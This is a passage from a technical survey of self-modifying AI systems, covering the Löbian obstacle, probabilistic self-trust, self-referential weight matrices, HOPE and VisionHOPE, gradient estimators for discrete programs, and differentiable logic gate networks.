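A faster proof searcher is harder to justify, although Schmidhuber gives it as an example of an easy improvement. Finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, so the justification again depends on soundness. The obstacle therefore applies to the Gödel machine when the value of a rewrite depends on later rewrites. The machine can still adopt a fixed strategy that it proves to be better, but it lacks a general way to justify changes to how it improves itself. Allowing such changes was the reason for making it fully self-referential.

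### Particular proofs and limited resources

Rice's theorem rarely prevents engineers from proving useful things about particular programs. A verifier can often prove that a given loop ends by showing that a counter falls to zero. An agent can also choose rewrites that are easy to analyse. It could group the possible states of the world into finitely many classes, include every transition between classes that might occur, and check them all. If the check finds no sequence of transitions that leads to frozen pipes, the rewrite is safe, and the agent has not had to assume that its own proof system is sound.

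This works if the parent has enough information about how the successor will behave. It works less well for a long chain of successors, because the parent cannot analyse the millionth program in detail until the 999,999th has designed it. The parent needs a general argument, such as "each program approves only safe successors, so the millionth is safe", which relies on proofs the parent has not checked. The Löbian obstacle also differs from Rice's theorem in that it blocks rewrites that look obviously good to people, such as the faster thermostat.

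The difficulty remains for real programs, which have limited time and memory. Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for systems with limited resources.

A more basic objection is that future AI may look nothing like these agents. In the discussion of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, one commenter wrote that the model might be one of 10¹⁰ equally plausible ones, which would make work on any single model unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky compared the work to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Someone who cannot give that description has probably misunderstood the game, even though the description is far from a working chess computer. The comparison justifies studying a simple case, but it gives little reason to think that a practical agent will use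 formal proofs to approve its successors. Agents that accept changes based on test scores do not meet the obstacle in this form.

### Agents that reason by probability

People trust their own future reasoning without proving it sound, and an agent might do the same by assigning probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. That year, Paul Christiano and colleagues found a consistent way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, if it allows a tiny margin of error. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, they spent a week at a workshop ruling out one version after another before they found one that seemed to work.

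But Fallenstein and Soares report that this system is vulnerable to almost the same form of the procrastination paradox as proof-based systems. The paradox can arise whenever an agent relies heavily enough on its later self, whether through proofs or probabilities.

An agent that relies on probability must also allow for new evidence, which can make a likely statement unlikely but cannot undo a proof. A parent may therefore have to approve a successor that will later disagree with it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open how a probabilistic agent should decide which successors to build.

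Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove some first results for such agents. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. The agent's policy specifies an action for each possible observation. A self-modifying action forces the agent to make a particular choice at some other observation. The effective policy is how the agent behaves after all such changes.

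Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent asks which action it would have wanted to commit to before it made its current observation. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy:

π* = the policy π that maximises E[u | the agent follows π]

Here u is utility and E is the expected value under the agent's original beliefs. Demski and colleagues assume that utility depends only on the effective policy, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for any self-modifying policy, another produces the same behaviour without self-modification. The result involves little trust because the agent decides everything in one calculation, which no practical agent could carry out.

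UDT 1.0 chooses the action for each observation separately, based on what it expects to choose elsewhere, and this can lead to a worse result. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button in each of two rounds. It knows which round it is in but doesn't remember its first choice. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that it chooses red in the other round, its expected payoff is $4.50 for red and $1 for green. It may therefore choose red both times, although it would gain $5 by modifying itself to choose green both times.

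One theorem excludes such cases by assuming that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in it also looks at least as good on its own. Demski and colleagues call this "bold and unjustifiable", because it simply assumes that the agent's decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces it, and also concludes that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. It needs five assumptions:

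- Each self-modifying action changes the choice at exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- Forcing a choice is worth exactly as much as leaving the policy alone when the agent would make that choice anyway.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will lead to.
- It is certain that the action it finds best at one observation is still best in combination with its best action at another.
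- It values "whatever choice turns out best" at least as highly as the best choice itself, even before it knows what that choice is.

The theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle, since the agent relies on its later decisions without predicting them. But the last assumption comes close to violating that principle. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent must also reason about its own probabilities, which requires something like Christiano's system, and no practical computer could run that.

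The theorem is about an agent that has no reason to change, because it already works out the best action at every observation and would gain nothing from faster code. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that could approve improvements. To cover a program that would benefit from thinking faster, the theory has to allow for calculations that the agent has not finished. Demski and colleagues suggest building on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. They conjecture, but have not proved, that a version of UDT 1.0 could then be shown to trust itself.

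## Networks that change their own weights

A neural network can change its own weights without first proving that the change is an improvement, if training has found starting weights whose later changes tend to help. In 1993, ten years before Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, his paper *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* described the first network with potential control over all of its own weights.

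### An address for every weight

Schmidhuber started from a recurrent network, which feeds its earlier activity back into itself and can therefore carry information from one step to the next. He gave every connection a binary address, much like the address of a memory cell, and added special units that use these addresses:

- Evaluation inputs report the network's latest errors.
- Analysing outputs specify the address of a weight to read, and a further input receives its value.
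- Modifying outputs specify the address of a weight to change, and a further output, Δ, specifies how much to add.

A network with 1,000 connections needs 10 units for each address, because 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 cases. The connections that produce the addresses also have addresses, so the network can change how it modifies its own weights.

Picking one address out of 1,000 is a discrete choice, which normally has no gradient. But the units output continuous numbers, so an address such as (0.9, 0.1) need not match any connection exactly. Schmidhuber's rule changes every weight, by an amount that depends on how close its address is:

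new weight = old weight + Δ × g(d²)

Here d is the distance between the address the network outputs and the connection's own address. The function g is smooth, equals 1 at distance zero and drops quickly towards 0 as the distance grows. Suppose g(d²) = e^(−10d²) and four connections have the addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the network outputs the address (0.9, 0.1) and Δ = 0.5, the weight at 10 rises by about 0.41, and the others each rise by less than 0.0002. A slight change in the address slightly changes all four amounts, so the chain rule gives a gradient through the choice of connection.

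The network changes its own weights during each training sequence. Afterwards, ordinary gradient descent adjusts the starting weights to reduce the total error over the sequence. Training therefore favours starting weights that lead to useful self-changes. The addressing scheme, the measure of error and this outer training process stay fixed.

The method needs a lot of memory and computation. Every current weight may depend on every starting weight, and the algorithm stores one derivative for each such pair. Memory therefore grows with the square of the number of connections, n. A network with 1,000 connections needs a million derivatives, and one with a million needs a trillion. The paper gives the time per step as n log n in the abstract but as n² log n at the end of the derivation. The second figure must be right, because the algorithm updates all n² derivatives at each step, and each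 update sums over the log n bits of an address. For 1,000 connections, that is roughly 10 million operations per step instead of 10,000.

Schmidhuber also warned of many local minima, settings that no small change improves even though much better ones exist elsewhere. The address function g probably contributes to this, because a narrow g is almost flat away from its peak, so the gradient barely indicates whether the network should have changed a different weight. Schmidhuber called the design a thought experiment and did not test it.

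### Fast weights and DeltaNet

Changing many weights at once is more efficient than addressing them one by one. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed a way to do this, now called a fast weight programmer. A "slow" network, whose weights stay fixed after training, changes the weights of a second, "fast" network as data arrive.

DeltaNet, from 2021, is a modern version. Its fast network is a weight matrix, a table of weights in which each row computes one output as a weighted sum of the inputs. The matrix stores associations between keys and values, both lists of numbers. For each new input, the slow network produces a key, a value, a query and a learning rate. DeltaNet looks up the value that the matrix currently returns for the key, then changes the matrix so that it returns something closer to the new value. It then uses the query to retrieve the output. This procedure is closely related to the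 attention mechanism in Transformers, the networks behind most language models.

DeltaNet can change what it has stored, but not how it forms keys, values and learning rates, because the slow weights determine these. Adding a third network to program the slow one leads to the regress of improvers, because the highest network still has fixed weights.

### A matrix that writes its own updates

To end the regress, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, merged the slow and fast networks into a single matrix, W. It follows four equations at each step:

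1. y, k, q, β = W φ(x)
2. v̄ = W φ(k)
3. v = W φ(q)
4. W(new) = W + σ(β) × (v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

From the input x, the matrix W computes an answer y, a key k, a query q and a number β that sets the learning rate. Applying W to k gives an old value v̄, and applying it to q gives a new value v. The last equation changes W so that its output for k moves towards v. The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and σ maps β into the range from 0 to 1. The outer product ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, giving a table the same size as W.

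A matrix with two inputs and one answer is enough to show one update. It needs six rows: one for the answer, two for the key, two for the query, and one for β. In this example, the two inputs are equal, so φ(x) = (0.5, 0.5) and each output is the average of its row.

| Row | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer y | 2, 4 | 3 | 3, 4 | 3.5 |
| Key, first part | 10, 10 | 10 | 10, 10 | 10 |
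| Key, second part | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Query, first part | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Query, second part | 10, 10 | 10 | 10, 10 | 10 |
| Rate β | −2, 2 | 0 | 0, 2 | 1 |

The key is (10, 0), which φ turns into almost exactly (1, 0), so v̄ is the first column of the matrix. The query is (0, 10), so v is the second column. The learning rate is σ(0) = 0.5. The update therefore moves the first column halfway towards the second and leaves the second unchanged.

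If the same input arrives again, the matrix's answer will be 3.5 instead of 3. The matrix has also raised its own learning rate to σ(1), or about 0.73, so the next update will cover almost three quarters of the distance between v̄ and v instead of half.

These equations don't check whether an update helped. As in the 1993 design, gradient descent trains the starting weights so that updates tend to be useful, and the matrix receives correct answers only as part of its input. Irie and colleagues replaced the single learning rate with four, one each for the rows that produce the answer, the key, the query and the learning rates themselves.

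### What the 2022 experiments found

Irie and colleagues gave the network labelled images from five classes, then asked it to classify a new image from one of them. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs, the self-referential matrix did no better than DeltaNet. Both scored 47.0% with one example per class, compared with 20% for guessing. With five examples per class, the self-referential matrix scored 61.4% and DeltaNet 62.7%. The task did not change, so there was little benefit in changing how the network learned.

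In another experiment, each network classified a stream of images and received each correct label one step later. After 74 steps, the stream switched without warning from handwritten characters to photographs. On the photographs, the self-referential matrix scored 53.3% and DeltaNet 50.4%. Both scored about 21% on the first photograph of each class, when they had no way of knowing its label. By the tenth, the self-referential matrix had reached 58.0% and DeltaNet 54.8%.

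Training was difficult. In many configurations, the network learned to give each new class a label it hadn't used yet but failed to learn from the feedback that followed. Processing many sequences at once in each training step helped most.

The researchers also trained each network to play six video games. On new levels, the self-referential matrix scored 20.0 on a standardised scale, DeltaNet 18.6, and a version of the matrix that could not modify itself 15.3. The gap between the first two is smaller than the typical variation between runs, about 1.8. Clearing the matrix's changes at regular intervals during a game lowered its score to 16.1, so most of the benefit came from changes that built up over a long time.

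The matrix could set the learning rates to any value from 0 to 1, but in the games they stayed between 0.50 and 0.65.

### A network with memory can do the same

Kirsch and Schmidhuber showed in the same year that a network with fixed weights and enough memory can compute anything a self-referential network can. The fixed-weight network stores the self-referential network's changing weights in its memory. At each step it reads them, does the same calculation and writes back the new values. The reverse also holds, because a network with fixed weights is a self-referential network that always leaves some of its numbers unchanged.

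In the small matrix above, for example, the first column moved halfway towards the second, so the matrix now gives the answer 3.5 and β = 1 for the input weights (0.5, 0.5). The original matrix gives the same outputs for the input weights (0.25, 0.75). A network could therefore keep the original matrix permanently, store a rule for converting the first pair of input weights into the second, and behave as if it had rewritten itself. Language models do something similar when they learn a task from examples in the prompt while their weights stay the same.

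The equivalence does not take size into account. An ordinary recurrent network with 1,000 units has 1,000 numbers that change as it runs, while a self-referential matrix with 1,000 inputs and outputs has about a million. The ordinary network would have to be far larger to imitate it. But the matrix cannot set its million weights independently, because it computes each update from only a few thousand numbers. Kirsch and Schmidhuber prove that any network that updates all its own variables has to reuse some of them. The outer product reuses each number in the key for a whole column of weights.

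Both kinds of network also need an outside optimiser, which sets the starting weights of the self-referential network, or the fixed weights and initial memory of the other. In all the experiments above, this optimiser was gradient descent. While such an optimiser is available, self-reference gives no advantage in what the network can compute, although it may make the network easier or harder to train.

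If researchers remove the outside optimiser, however, a weight that the network cannot modify would keep its initial random value, since nothing else could improve it. Kirsch and Schmidhuber concede that a network might still work well with some weights fixed at random, but they did not explore this. They tested self-referential networks without an outside optimiser by running the better-performing versions more often.

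The matrix's changes are also short-lived. In the game experiments, the network returned to its initial weights at the start of each episode. The changes count as self-modification because they govern later behaviour and learning within an episode, but over a longer period they look more like temporary state. By contrast, language models that retrain on data they wrote themselves keep their weight changes.

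### HOPE: self-modification in a language model

The 2022 matrix must finish each update before it can process the next input, which makes training on long texts slow. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model called HOPE that reduces this problem.

In a Transformer, fixed matrices turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a key, a value and a query. HOPE replaces most of these matrices with small networks that keep learning as the model reads. One network stores content, two produce keys and values, and two more produce the learning rate and the retention, which is the share of the old contents to keep. They update themselves as follows:

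1. The networks produce a key, a value, a learning rate and a retention for the current token.
2. Each network processes the value to produce a target for itself.
3. Each network fades its old contents according to the retention, then takes a gradient step that brings its output for the key closer to its target.

The gradient step is a fixed rule, but the networks set its targets and size. To save time, HOPE splits the text into chunks and calculates all the keys, targets and gradients in a chunk in parallel, using the networks as they stood when the chunk began. HOPE also has a chain of ordinary network blocks that update at different frequencies, so that some store recent information and others keep older knowledge.

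Behrouz and colleagues trained versions of HOPE with up to 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. At that size, HOPE averaged 58.0% on eight language tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans, an earlier model with a memory that learns as it reads, and 53.4% for a Transformer. Preventing the network that produces values from changing after training lowered HOPE's average by 3 points, and doing the same to the network that produces keys lowered it by 1.2. Removing the chain of blocks lowered it by 0.8. Self-modification therefore seems to account for a good part of the improvement. Behrouz and colleagues describe the matrix for queries as never adapting, yet one of their tests stops it from adapting, so it is unclear which parts of the tested model could change.

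HOPE's results on learning new tasks without forgetting old ones are weaker evidence for self-modification, because the models tested used standard attention instead of the self-modifying networks. The researchers made these models by adapting existing Llama models so that their ordinary blocks updated at different frequencies. The Transformer remained better than HOPE at exact recall. It found a number hidden in a 16,000-token text 94.2% of the time, compared with 78.2% for HOPE.

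In another set of tests, the models had to decide whether a string follows a simple rule, such as containing an even number of ones. HOPE and the 2022 matrix both scored 100% on every rule, while the Transformer and DeltaNet each scored 0% on two of them. However, an LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997 with fixed weights and a memory, also scored 100% on every rule, as one would expect from Kirsch and Schmidhuber's equivalence. HOPE's advantage over the LSTM and the 2022 matrix is that it can be trained in parallel.

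### Self-changes that grow out of control

A network that produces its own learning rate can make its weights grow without limit. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *VisionHOPE*, which applies HOPE's self-modifying component to images. Their network scans the parts of an image in four directions and updates five memories as it goes, one each for content, keys, values, learning rate and retention. These memories are plain matrices, where HOPE uses small networks.

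If each memory, key and value were a single number, the update would be

M(new) = M × (α − ηk² − η(k − v)k)

where M is the memory, α the retention, η the learning rate, k the key and v the value. Take α = 0.9, η = 1, k = 1 and v = −1. The bracket is then 0.9 − 1 − 2 = −2.1, so the update more than doubles the size of the memory and flips its sign. Ten such updates would make it about 1,700 times larger. Since the memories also produce k, v, η and α, the growth can feed on itself.

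Peng and colleagues limit the learning rate by keeping η × |k − v| below 1 − α and ηk² at or below 2α. In the example, the first limit reduces the learning rate from 1 to about 0.05, so the bracket becomes 0.9 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.75 and the memory shrinks. They prove that with both limits, by a standard measure of a matrix's size, no memory can grow larger than it was at the start of the image.

Without the first limit, the calculation broke down early in training. VisionHOPE applies this limit as a smooth curve. In a variant that simply cut the learning rate off at the limit, the network produced steps that were too large, and had to be cut, in 49.7% of updates. The second limit affected only 0.0044% of updates, and removing it made no difference to accuracy.

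Self-modification works in VisionHOPE but adds little accuracy. The full model classified 82.3% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, compared with 81.7% when only the content memory could change within an image. The largest version scored 85.6%, and the best comparable models scored 85.5%.

The stability proof also implies that the five memories cannot change independently, because each one always equals its starting value multiplied by a matrix that all five share. As in the small example above, a changed memory gives the same output as the original would for a transformed input. VisionHOPE is therefore mathematically the same as a network that keeps its starting memories fixed and stores only the shared matrix, which is 16 by 16 in the tested models. It discards this matrix at the end of each image.

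### Whether a network can change its own wiring

All of these systems keep the architecture their designers gave them. The 2022 matrix can change every number it contains, but it cannot add a row, connect itself to another layer or replace one of its four equations. It could in principle disconnect an input by setting the right weights to zero, but the network would still do the same multiplications, and nothing in the update rule favours exact zeros.

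Dataflow matrix machines come closest to an exception. *Programming Patterns in Dataflow Matrix Machines and Generalized Recurrent Neural Nets* (Bukatin, Matthews and Radul, 2016) describes networks with an unlimited supply of neurons, each with a built-in function such as adding or multiplying. A single matrix holds the weights of all possible connections, and only finitely many are non-zero at any time. A weight of zero means the connection doesn't exist, and a neuron without connections takes up no memory or computing time. Changing a zero to another number therefore adds a connection and may bring a new neuron into the network.

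The signals in these machines can be numbers, vectors or whole matrices. One neuron, called Self, outputs the matrix that currently defines the network. Other neurons can read this matrix and send changes to Self. Self adds them up, and the result defines the network for the next step. Bukatin and Anthony (2018), in *Dataflow Matrix Machines and V-values*, argue that this is more robust than Schmidhuber's 1993 scheme, in which a small error in an address can change the wrong weight. With matrices as signals, the network doesn't need to encode addresses as numbers.

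This representation also allows gradual changes to structure. In the two-weight network from the first section, where the correct answer was 2, multiplying gave 1 and adding would have given 2.5. A dataflow matrix machine can contain both a multiplying neuron and an adding neuron, and combine 80% of the multiplying neuron's output with 20% of the adding neuron's. The result is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3, and the error falls from 1 to 0.49. Shifting the weights further, until the multiplying neuron's weight is zero, completes the replacement.

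Such a machine can also copy part of itself, including the connections that lead into that part, and repeat this to build elaborate patterns. A programmer still has to supply the built-in functions, and the cycle of combining signals and then applying those functions stays fixed.

The main weakness is that people have to write the changes. Bukatin and colleagues' example program, which detects repeated characters in a string, has nine neurons and ten connections, all chosen by hand. They estimate that an ordinary recurrent network would need a few hundred neurons for the same job, even with a small alphabet. In 2018 Bukatin and Anthony still described learning as a future use. They had shown that a network could send a wave of changes through its own matrix, but not that it could improve itself by changing its wiring. A gradient can measure the effect of adding any one connection, but a network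 with unlimited neurons has unlimited possible connections, so the system needs a way to choose which ones to try.

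## Learning program code by gradient descent

Trying possible connections or instructions one by one is slow, so some researchers have tried using gradient descent to choose them. They write an interpreter for programs with gaps, then train the contents of the gaps much as they would a network's weights. The systems in this section don't rewrite themselves, but an agent that used gradients to edit its own code would face the same difficulties.

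### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017), in *REBAR*, illustrate the problem with a single gate, which is either on (b = 1) or off (b = 0). Its error is

error = (b − 0.45)²

This gives 0.3025 if the gate is on and 0.2025 if it is off, so the gate should be off.

Suppose a program turns the gate on whenever a setting s is above 0.5. The error is 0.3025 at s = 0.7 and still 0.3025 at s = 0.69, so the gradient is zero. The error changes only at s = 0.5, where it jumps and has no gradient. Gradient descent therefore leaves s at 0.7, although s = 0.4 would give a lower error.

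Making the choice random removes the jump. If the gate is on with probability p, the average error is

p × 0.3025 + (1 − p) × 0.2025 = 0.2025 + 0.1p

The gradient is now 0.1 for every value of p, so gradient descent correctly lowers p to 0. But this calculation uses the error of every possible outcome. One gate has two outcomes, while 100 gates have about 10³⁰, so a larger program needs some way to estimate the gradient.

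### Why code is harder than a single gate

Changing one symbol, such as the "less than" in the thermostat example, can completely change a program's behaviour, so one program's error is a poor predictor of the errors of similar programs.

The value of one instruction also depends on the others. Suppose a program has ten instructions, each chosen from ten options, and only one combination gives the right output. Picking every instruction at random gives a one in ten billion chance of a working program. Raising the probability of one correct instruction from 10% to 20% doubles that chance, to two in ten billion. The average error has a gradient, but it is far too small to detect by sampling programs and running them.

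### Ways to estimate the gradient

The simplest method is a continuous relaxation, which replaces the choice with a weighted mixture of the options. For the gate, this means using p itself in place of b, as if the gate could be 30% on:

error = (p − 0.45)², with gradient 2 × (p − 0.45)

Gradient descent then settles at p = 0.45, where the error is zero, which no real gate can match. Rounding 0.45 down to 0 raises the error to 0.2025, and this loss of performance is called the discretisation gap. Rounding picks the better option here, but with several gates it may not.

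The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, runs the real gate. It samples b, measures the error, and makes choices that led to low errors more likely. Its estimate of the gradient is

error / p if the gate came out on, and −error / (1 − p) if it came out off

At p = 0.5, the estimate is 0.605 half the time and −0.405 the other half. The average is the correct value, 0.1, but each estimate is off by 0.505, about five times that value. Even after averaging 100 samples, the typical error is about half the correct value.

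Subtracting a baseline from the error can reduce this noise. If the baseline is the average error, 0.2525, both estimates become exactly 0.1. The baseline removes all the noise here because there is only one gate. When a program samples thousands of gates at once, most of the variation in the error for any one gate comes from the other gates, and a baseline cannot remove all of it.

The straight-through estimator also samples a real gate, but it calculates the gradient as if b were a continuous number that moved in step with p. The error then changes with b at the rate 2 × (b − 0.45), which is 1.1 when the gate is on and −0.9 when it is off. At p = 0.3 the average is

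0.3 × 1.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.3

The true gradient is 0.1, so this estimate has the wrong sign, and gradient descent raises p instead of lowering it. The sign is wrong at every p below 0.45 and right above it, so p ends up near 0.45 and the gate keeps switching at random. The rate of −0.9 correctly reflects that turning the gate slightly on would lower the error. But the gate can only be off or fully on, and the error is higher when it is fully on.

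The Gumbel-softmax is a compromise between a mixture and a sample. It adds random noise to the score of each option, then turns the scores into a mixture whose sharpness depends on a temperature setting. At p = 0.5, a random draw that makes the gate 60% on at temperature 1 makes it 98% on at temperature 0.1. A low temperature comes close to a real choice, but most draws have almost no slope and a few have a very steep one, which makes the gradient estimate noisy. A high temperature reduces this noise but brings back the errors of the mixture.

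Tucker and colleagues found that, in the single-gate example, the Gumbel-softmax settled on a gate that still switched at random, though a lower temperature gave an acceptable answer. Their own estimator, REBAR, uses the Gumbel-softmax to make the score-function estimator less noisy while keeping its estimates correct on average. Each REBAR step takes twice as much computation as a step with the Gumbel-softmax alone.

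### TerpreT: gradient descent against solvers

Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) gave the same programming tasks to gradient descent and to conventional search methods. They described the tasks in TerpreT, a language for specifying an interpreter together with the unknown parts of the program it runs. Their software turns each description into separate versions for gradient descent, integer linear programming, Z3 and Sketch. The last two are systems that search for programs by solving logical constraints.

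One of their toy programs fills a tape with bits, each of which depends on the two before it. A four-entry table gives the next bit for each possible pair, and these entries are the whole program. The gradient version gives each entry a probability of being 1, and the interpreter passes probabilities along the tape instead of bits. Training raises the probability of the correct final bit. The result is an ordinary program only if the probabilities in the table reach 0 or 1.

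The 12 tasks covered Turing machines (simple theoretical computers with a tape), logic circuits and two kinds of low-level code. Each task came with 5 to 16 examples of inputs and correct outputs. Each solver had one attempt of up to four hours. Plain gradient descent had 20 random starts. A tuned form, with additions such as random noise in the gradient, had up to 2,400 runs over many settings. For seven of the tasks, the table shows the share of gradient descent runs that found a correct program and the time each solver took.

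| Task | Plain gradient descent | Tuned, best settings | Tuned, all settings | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine: invert bits | 100% | 100% | 51% | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Turing machine: subtract one from a binary number | 5% | 25% | 2% | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Circuit: full adder (adds three bits) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Circuit: add two 2-bit numbers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 174 s | 355 s |
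| Code with branches: read an array element | 15% | 50% | 1.1% | 14 s | 4.3 s |
| Code with branches: subtract one from each array element | 0% | 5% | 0.04% | Not solved | 559 s |
| Code with branches: find an item in a linked list | 0% | 0% | 0% | Not solved | 5,493 s |

Of the 12 tasks, gradient descent solved six at least once, Z3 solved eight and Sketch solved all 12. Gradient descent was slow even where it worked. A plain run on the binary subtraction task took 163 seconds and succeeded one time in 20, so finding a correct program took almost an hour on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for Z3. The full adder needs only five gates, but none of the 2,400 tuned runs found it. Another 2,400 runs, trained for five times as long, produced three successes.

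Gaunt and colleagues designed a puzzle that shows how gradient descent can fail. It has a ring of bits in which the first bit is 0 and every bit must equal its neighbours, so the answer is all 0s. During training, each bit is represented by its probability of being 1, and gradient descent often gets stuck at arrangements such as 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0. If a bit between a 0 and a 1 has probability p of being 1, it matches the 0 with probability 1 − p and the 1 with probability p. Training maximises the product, p × (1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. Any small change to that bit therefore makes the result worse, although changing the whole run of 1s to 0s would solve the puzzle.

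Gaunt and colleagues prove that the number of these arrangements grows exponentially with the length of the ring. A ring of 128 bits has more than 10¹⁹ of them. The proof shows only that the gradient is zero at each one, but the experiments suggest that training often ends at one. Plain gradient descent solved the puzzle in 53% of runs with 8 bits, 14% with 16 and none with 32. Tuning helped up to 64 bits, but no settings worked for 128.

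Gradient descent succeeded more often when it had more parts than it needed. With only the two gates needed to build a NAND gate (which is off only when both inputs are on), it succeeded in 36% of runs. With a third gate, it succeeded in 60%. Extra gates and wires also helped with the full adder, and the unneeded ones could be removed afterwards. The solvers, by contrast, generally took longer on larger problems.

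### After TerpreT

Gaunt and colleagues concluded that gradient descent was the wrong tool for finding a program that fits a few examples. They expected machine learning to help more with program writing that relied on large amounts of data and natural language, and language models have since proved them right. When these models are trained on existing code, gradient descent changes only their weights. The trained models then write programs as text, so no gradient has to pass through the programs.

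Gradients through code are still useful when the code stays fixed and only its numbers change. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) applies them to simulations of epidemics, companies and a society that harvests sugar. The simulated people make discrete choices, such as which company to join, so the researchers have to use approximate gradients. They use these to fit settings such as how strongly people prefer work to leisure, but not to change the rules for making choices. Fitting the settings this way takes less computation than methods without gradients.

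### Circuits with millions of gates

Differentiable logic gate networks, which Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, are the best evidence that gradient descent can find discrete structure. Each unit takes two inputs from the previous layer and learns which of the 16 possible two-input logic gates to apply. During training, the unit outputs a weighted mixture of all 16. AND becomes multiplication, for example, so inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. For the same inputs, OR gives 0.98, and a unit that is half AND and half OR outputs 0.85.

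After training, each unit keeps only its highest-weighted gate, leaving a circuit that runs very efficiently. To classify an image, the circuit counts how many of the final gates assigned to each category are on and picks the category with the highest count. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained circuits with about three million gates on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The number of possible circuits of that size has about 3.7 million digits.

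Gradient descent can train three million gates but usually fails to find the five needed for a full adder. One likely reason is the larger network's spare capacity, which also helped in TerpreT. Another is that image classification allows partial success. One wrong gate can make an adder useless, while an image classifier with thousands of wrong gates may lose only a little accuracy, so the network can improve gradually. The task is also simpler because, in the original design, the wiring between gates is random and fixed, and the circuit has no loops or branches.

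Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2026) report in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* that adding layers to the usual design still reduces accuracy, partly because the gradients become very small. They trace this to how each unit represents its choice of gate. A more compact representation makes the model four times smaller and lets it train in 8.5 times fewer steps, with similar or better accuracy on a 100-category version of the image test.

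### Closing the discretisation gap

Yousefi and colleagues found that turning the trained mixtures into real gates could lower accuracy by about 3%. Almost half the units (49.81%) were still about as evenly mixed between gates as before training. The researchers then combined the Gumbel-softmax with the straight-through estimator, so that each unit used a single gate during training as well. This reduced the drop in accuracy by 98%, left no units this evenly mixed and made training 4.5 times faster. They attribute the improvement mainly to the random noise that the Gumbel-softmax adds, which favours solutions that small changes don't disturb.

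Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, tested this explanation by separating the noise from the use of single gates. On handwritten digits, at the highest temperature tested, the largest gaps during training were:

| | Without noise | With Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of gates | 24 points | 40 points |
| One gate at a time | 0 points | 1.1 points |

Noise therefore widened the gap, and using one gate at a time nearly or completely removed it. Kim explains that a mixture can do well by spreading its weight over several gates, none of which works well alone. By the end of training, the gaps in the first row had mostly closed, to 0.6 and 2.1 points. The mixture without noise had almost no gap at temperatures of 1 or below.

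In Kim's tests, combining noise with single gates worked poorly at low temperatures. Accuracy fell from about 98% to 51% on the digits, and it fell to 19% on CIFAR-10. Kim attributes this to training reinforcing whichever gate the noise happens to pick early on. An adjustment called CAGE, which keeps the temperature high until the units become more certain, raised the CIFAR-10 result to 58%. However, Yousefi and colleagues reached 57% on CIFAR-10 at the same low temperature of 0.05, using a larger network that needed about 600,000 training steps to get close to its best result. Kim trained for only 60,000 steps, so slow learning may explain some of the drop.

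A circuit with no discretisation gap can still have poorly chosen gates. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, compared several methods on CIFAR-10. On one small network, CAGE reached 63.3% accuracy, while training a mixture and rounding it at the end reached 64.6%. On two other networks, CAGE was ahead by little more than half a percentage point. Fixing every gate two-thirds of the way through training and then continuing gave the best result on the first network, 66.4%.

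Gerlach also proves that rounding can fail even when the mixture has zero error and every unit is almost certain. Suppose ten gates feed into an output that counts how many are on, and the correct count is 1. If each gate is 10% on, the mixture adds up to 1 and the error is zero. But every gate is 90% off, so rounding turns them all off and the count becomes 0. The same happens with 1,000 gates that are each 99.9% off. The proof doesn't show how often training ends this way, since a mixture with one gate fully on and the rest off would also have zero error.

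An obvious remedy is to use the gradient to choose which gate to keep. To test this, Gerlach fixed one unit at a time to a single gate, left the rest of the network as a mixture, and compared the change in error with the gradient's prediction. The predictions were good for the gate a unit already favoured, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.99 across the layers of the first network. But the correlations were negative in every layer for the gate with the best predicted change, and many switches predicted to reduce the error increased it.

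The difference comes from the size of the change. Keeping the favoured gate typically changed a unit's output by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching to the gate with the best predicted result changed it by about 0.65. Gerlach tried allowing only the switches that changed the output least, but with separate images for choosing and testing the gates, this was no more reliable than keeping the favoured gate.

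## Choosing a network's architecture by gradient descent

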